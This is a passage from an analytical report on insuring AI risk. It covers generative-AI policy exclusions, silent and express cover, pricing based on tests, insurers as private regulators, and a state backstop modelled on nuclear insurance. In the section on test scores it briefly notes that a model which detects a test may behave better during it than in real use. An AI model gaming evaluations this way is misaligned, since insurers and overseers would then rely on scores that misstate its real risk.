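A shared fault would also raise the legal question of whether, for example, 10,000 wrong answers from one faulty model are one event or 10,000. The answer is unclear, and large sums would depend on it because many policies limit what the insurer pays for each event. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two.

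### Exclusions, silence and express cover

Most of the policies that businesses hold today don't mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover, because the policy may pay for an AI loss that nobody had in mind when setting the price. The main effort to end it in the United States has come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk and writes standard wording for insurers. Its exclusions for generative AI became available in January 2026. They apply to general liability insurance, the policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of three of them:

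| ISO form | What it excludes if generative AI is involved |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

Suppose a furniture shop's AI assistant tells a customer she needn't fix a bookcase to the wall, and the bookcase falls on her. The shop would probably have to pay for her injuries itself if its policy included the first form, but would still be covered under the second. Either form would remove cover if the assistant falsely told customers that a rival sold stolen goods. Neither form matters much if the assistant promises a refund the shop doesn't owe, because general liability insurance doesn't normally pay for that.

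ISO defines generative AI broadly, as a system that learns from data and can create content or responses. The definition covers both a tool that drafts emails and an agent that moves money, although the agent can do much more damage.

W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own AI exclusions. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests by April, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. But insurers don't have to use the exclusions they get approved, and in July a lawyer told Jergler that nobody would know how widely they were being used until policies came up for renewal. By November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most businesses hadn't checked whether their policies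 had one, according to Lucas's *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (2026).

Most insurers have still not taken a position on AI losses. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND read insurers' filings with state regulators and found that some exclude these losses while most don't mention them (Hinton, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, 2026). The analytics company CyberCube drew up a grid of six kinds of AI event and eleven kinds of policy, but left all 66 squares blank because coverage depends on each insurer's wording (Hinton, *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*, 2026).

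A policy that doesn't mention AI is usually better for a business than one that excludes it, since American courts tend to read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour. But the business may have to go to court to get paid, and the insurer never charged for the risk. The same problem arose with cyber risk. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, the Lloyd's insurance market in London made its members state whether their property policies covered losses from cyberattacks.

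Some insurers now explicitly cover AI losses. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, 14 of which offer explicit cover. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has insured against models that get worse over time. Armilla covers losses from false answers, and Coalition helps companies respond to deepfakes. Leung and colleagues relied mostly on insurers' public statements, so they treat their count as an upper limit on the cover that exists.

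Express cover is also small, and CSIS reports that it stops at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance in total, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle one copyright case. Insurers also control the shared risk by excluding widespread failures at the companies that supply the models. This protects insurers but leaves small businesses without cover for the kind of loss they can do least about. The exclusion may also be hard to enforce, because without detailed logs nobody can tell whether the model or the customer's own software caused a mistake.

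### Could a test score replace a claims record?

Insurers that lack claims data can test the system instead. CSIS describes how Munich Re did its own evaluation of a mortgage-screening tool before insuring the tool's performance. Trout and colleagues want to extend this approach to agents, using realistic tests to estimate how often a system fails and red-teaming to estimate how bad a failure can get. Tests have an advantage over a claims record because they measure the current version of one customer's system, while the record averages many systems, most of them out of date.

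An insurer needs to predict claims, but a test measures only failures. Suppose an agent that pays invoices makes one wrong payment in 10,000 during testing, and the customer has a million invoices a year. If real invoices are like the test ones, the agent will make 100 wrong payments a year. If staff catch 90 of them and the other ten cost $5,000 each, the yearly loss is $50,000. If staff have learned to trust the agent and catch only 50, the loss is $250,000, even though the test score is the same. The insurer also has to know which of these losses the policy covers.

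*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) concludes that insurers should base premiums on each customer's tasks rather than on the product, because the loss depends on what the agent did and where it did it. A score for the model alone would be the same for a law firm that uses it to summarise documents and a broker that lets it trade.

Red-teaming is a weaker basis for setting premiums than Trout and colleagues suggest. They argue that a system that withstands sustained attack has a much smaller risk of extreme losses, but this holds only for the attacks the testers tried. A discount for good scores also gives customers a reason to prepare their systems for the test, and a model that detects the test may behave better during it than in use.

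An insurer could check whether scores predict claims by recording each customer's score before the policy starts, measuring how much the customer uses AI, and comparing claims per unit of use for high and low scorers in the same industry. This takes far fewer claims than the classical standard requires. If the half of customers with better scores truly have half as many claims as the others, the insurer needs about 70 claims in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they have only 20% fewer, it needs about 635.

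The insurer would then have to repeat the comparison as models change. If high scorers continued to have fewer claims through several generations of models, it could reasonably trust a new model's score before any claims came in. Trout and colleagues accept that insurers do not yet know which tests best predict claims. Even a well-proven score would mostly help price ordinary losses, because a shared fault that no test detected would cause losses for customers with good and bad scores alike.

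### Insurers as private regulators

Some researchers hope that insurers will make AI safer as well as pay for its failures. An insurer loses money when the businesses it covers have accidents, so it has a reason to find out what prevents accidents and to require those measures. Many businesses have to comply because they can't operate without insurance, which their own customers and lenders insist on. Insurers can also change their conditions every year.

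Insurers have good precedents for helping to reduce risks. American insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, which was causing fires. Malpractice insurers later shared their claims with American anaesthetists, who used them to work out safer practices, and doctors who adopted these practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues report that the study of claims is widely regarded as a major reason for the fall, though better equipment presumably helped too. But AI insurers don't yet have two advantages the anaesthetists had, which were plenty of claims to study and safer practices that remained safer for years.

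The evidence on whether cyber insurers reduce harm is mixed. Trout and colleagues cite a German survey in which losses at insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with about 250% across the economy. But insured businesses may have been more careful to begin with, and Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars are generally sceptical. Insurance that pays ransoms may even encourage attackers. When insurers were competing hard for customers, they had little power to demand basic protections such as a second login step. They raised prices abruptly after ransomware losses surged in 2020 and 2021.

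Insurers have much less reason to prevent a catastrophe than an ordinary accident. If a policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether the customer's AI does $50 million of damage or $50 billion. It also has no financial reason to prevent harm that never leads to a claim, such as a gradual loss of skills among people who rely on chatbots.

Excluding AI is also easier than learning how to make it safer. CSIS calls this regulation "by withdrawal", since insurers discourage the use of AI without telling businesses what they could do to get cover. It argues that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively forbidden. That is probably right for a small supplier whose customers ask for proof of insurance, but much less so for the companies that build the models. Anthropic could pay its $1.5 billion settlement without insurance, so an insurer that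 refused to cover the company would have little power over how it tests its models.

Private regulation also raises a question of accountability, because insurers aren't elected and no law requires them to consider public interests that don't affect their losses. CSIS takes this objection seriously but replies that the alternative is often a law that never passes or is out of date by the time it does. This reply is stronger for everyday losses, where insurers' interests and the public's mostly coincide, than for catastrophes.

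Insurers can set useful conditions only if they can check whether customers meet them. CSIS considers insurers' lack of information the most fundamental problem, because they can't see which models a business runs or whether the safeguards it describes exist. The insurer Beazley now asks customers structured questions about how they manage AI, but businesses often answer such questionnaires wrongly. CSIS therefore wants governments to license independent organisations to verify the answers.

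### A state backstop on the nuclear model

Private insurers can't cover the largest losses at any realistic price, so CSIS and Trout and colleagues both propose that the government take on part of the risk. Their model is the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, which divides the cost into layers. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million. The nuclear industry pays about the next $13 billion, whichever company had the accident, and the government is responsible for the rest.

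This arrangement limits private insurers' losses, so they can price the first layer. It also gives every nuclear company a reason to care about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and an insurer they jointly own gives discounts for good results. Trout and colleagues think AI developers could form a similar mutual insurer.

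The industry layer would be harder to build for AI. The United States has about 95 reactors, so a $13 billion layer comes to roughly $140 million per reactor. Five frontier developers splitting the same amount would owe $2.6 billion each. The largest could probably pay that in a normal year, but a catastrophe bad enough to require it might also destroy the market value of all five.

Deciding who has to pay would also be harder after an AI catastrophe than after a nuclear accident, where it is clear which plant released the radiation. The developer might blame the business that gave an agent too much access, and the business might blame the model. If an attacker had used a model whose weights anyone can download, there might be nobody to collect from. Price-Anderson mostly avoids such disputes by making one party responsible, and an AI law would also have to choose the responsible party in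 advance.

A backstop can also make companies less careful, because somebody else pays for the worst outcomes. Trout and colleagues mention evidence of this in the American terrorism insurance programme, which they regard as a plain subsidy. They prefer Price-Anderson, which has earned the government a modest profit. However, any scheme that covers rare disasters will look profitable until a big one happens. The government can better guard against carelessness by making its backstop conditional on security measures and disclosure, which it can demand before a catastrophe but not afterwards.

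CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop now and introduce it in stages. It would start with a national incident database, because that is the cheapest of its proposals and the others depend on the data. Waiting too long can also do harm. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers quickly excluded terrorism, and airlines and builders whose lenders required that cover had to stop work until the government stepped in.

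Even a generous backstop would be small compared with the losses in the worst scenarios. Trout and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion in direct health-related losses in the United States alone. If an engineered pandemic cost as much, the first two layers of a scheme the size of Price-Anderson would cover about 0.1% of the losses.
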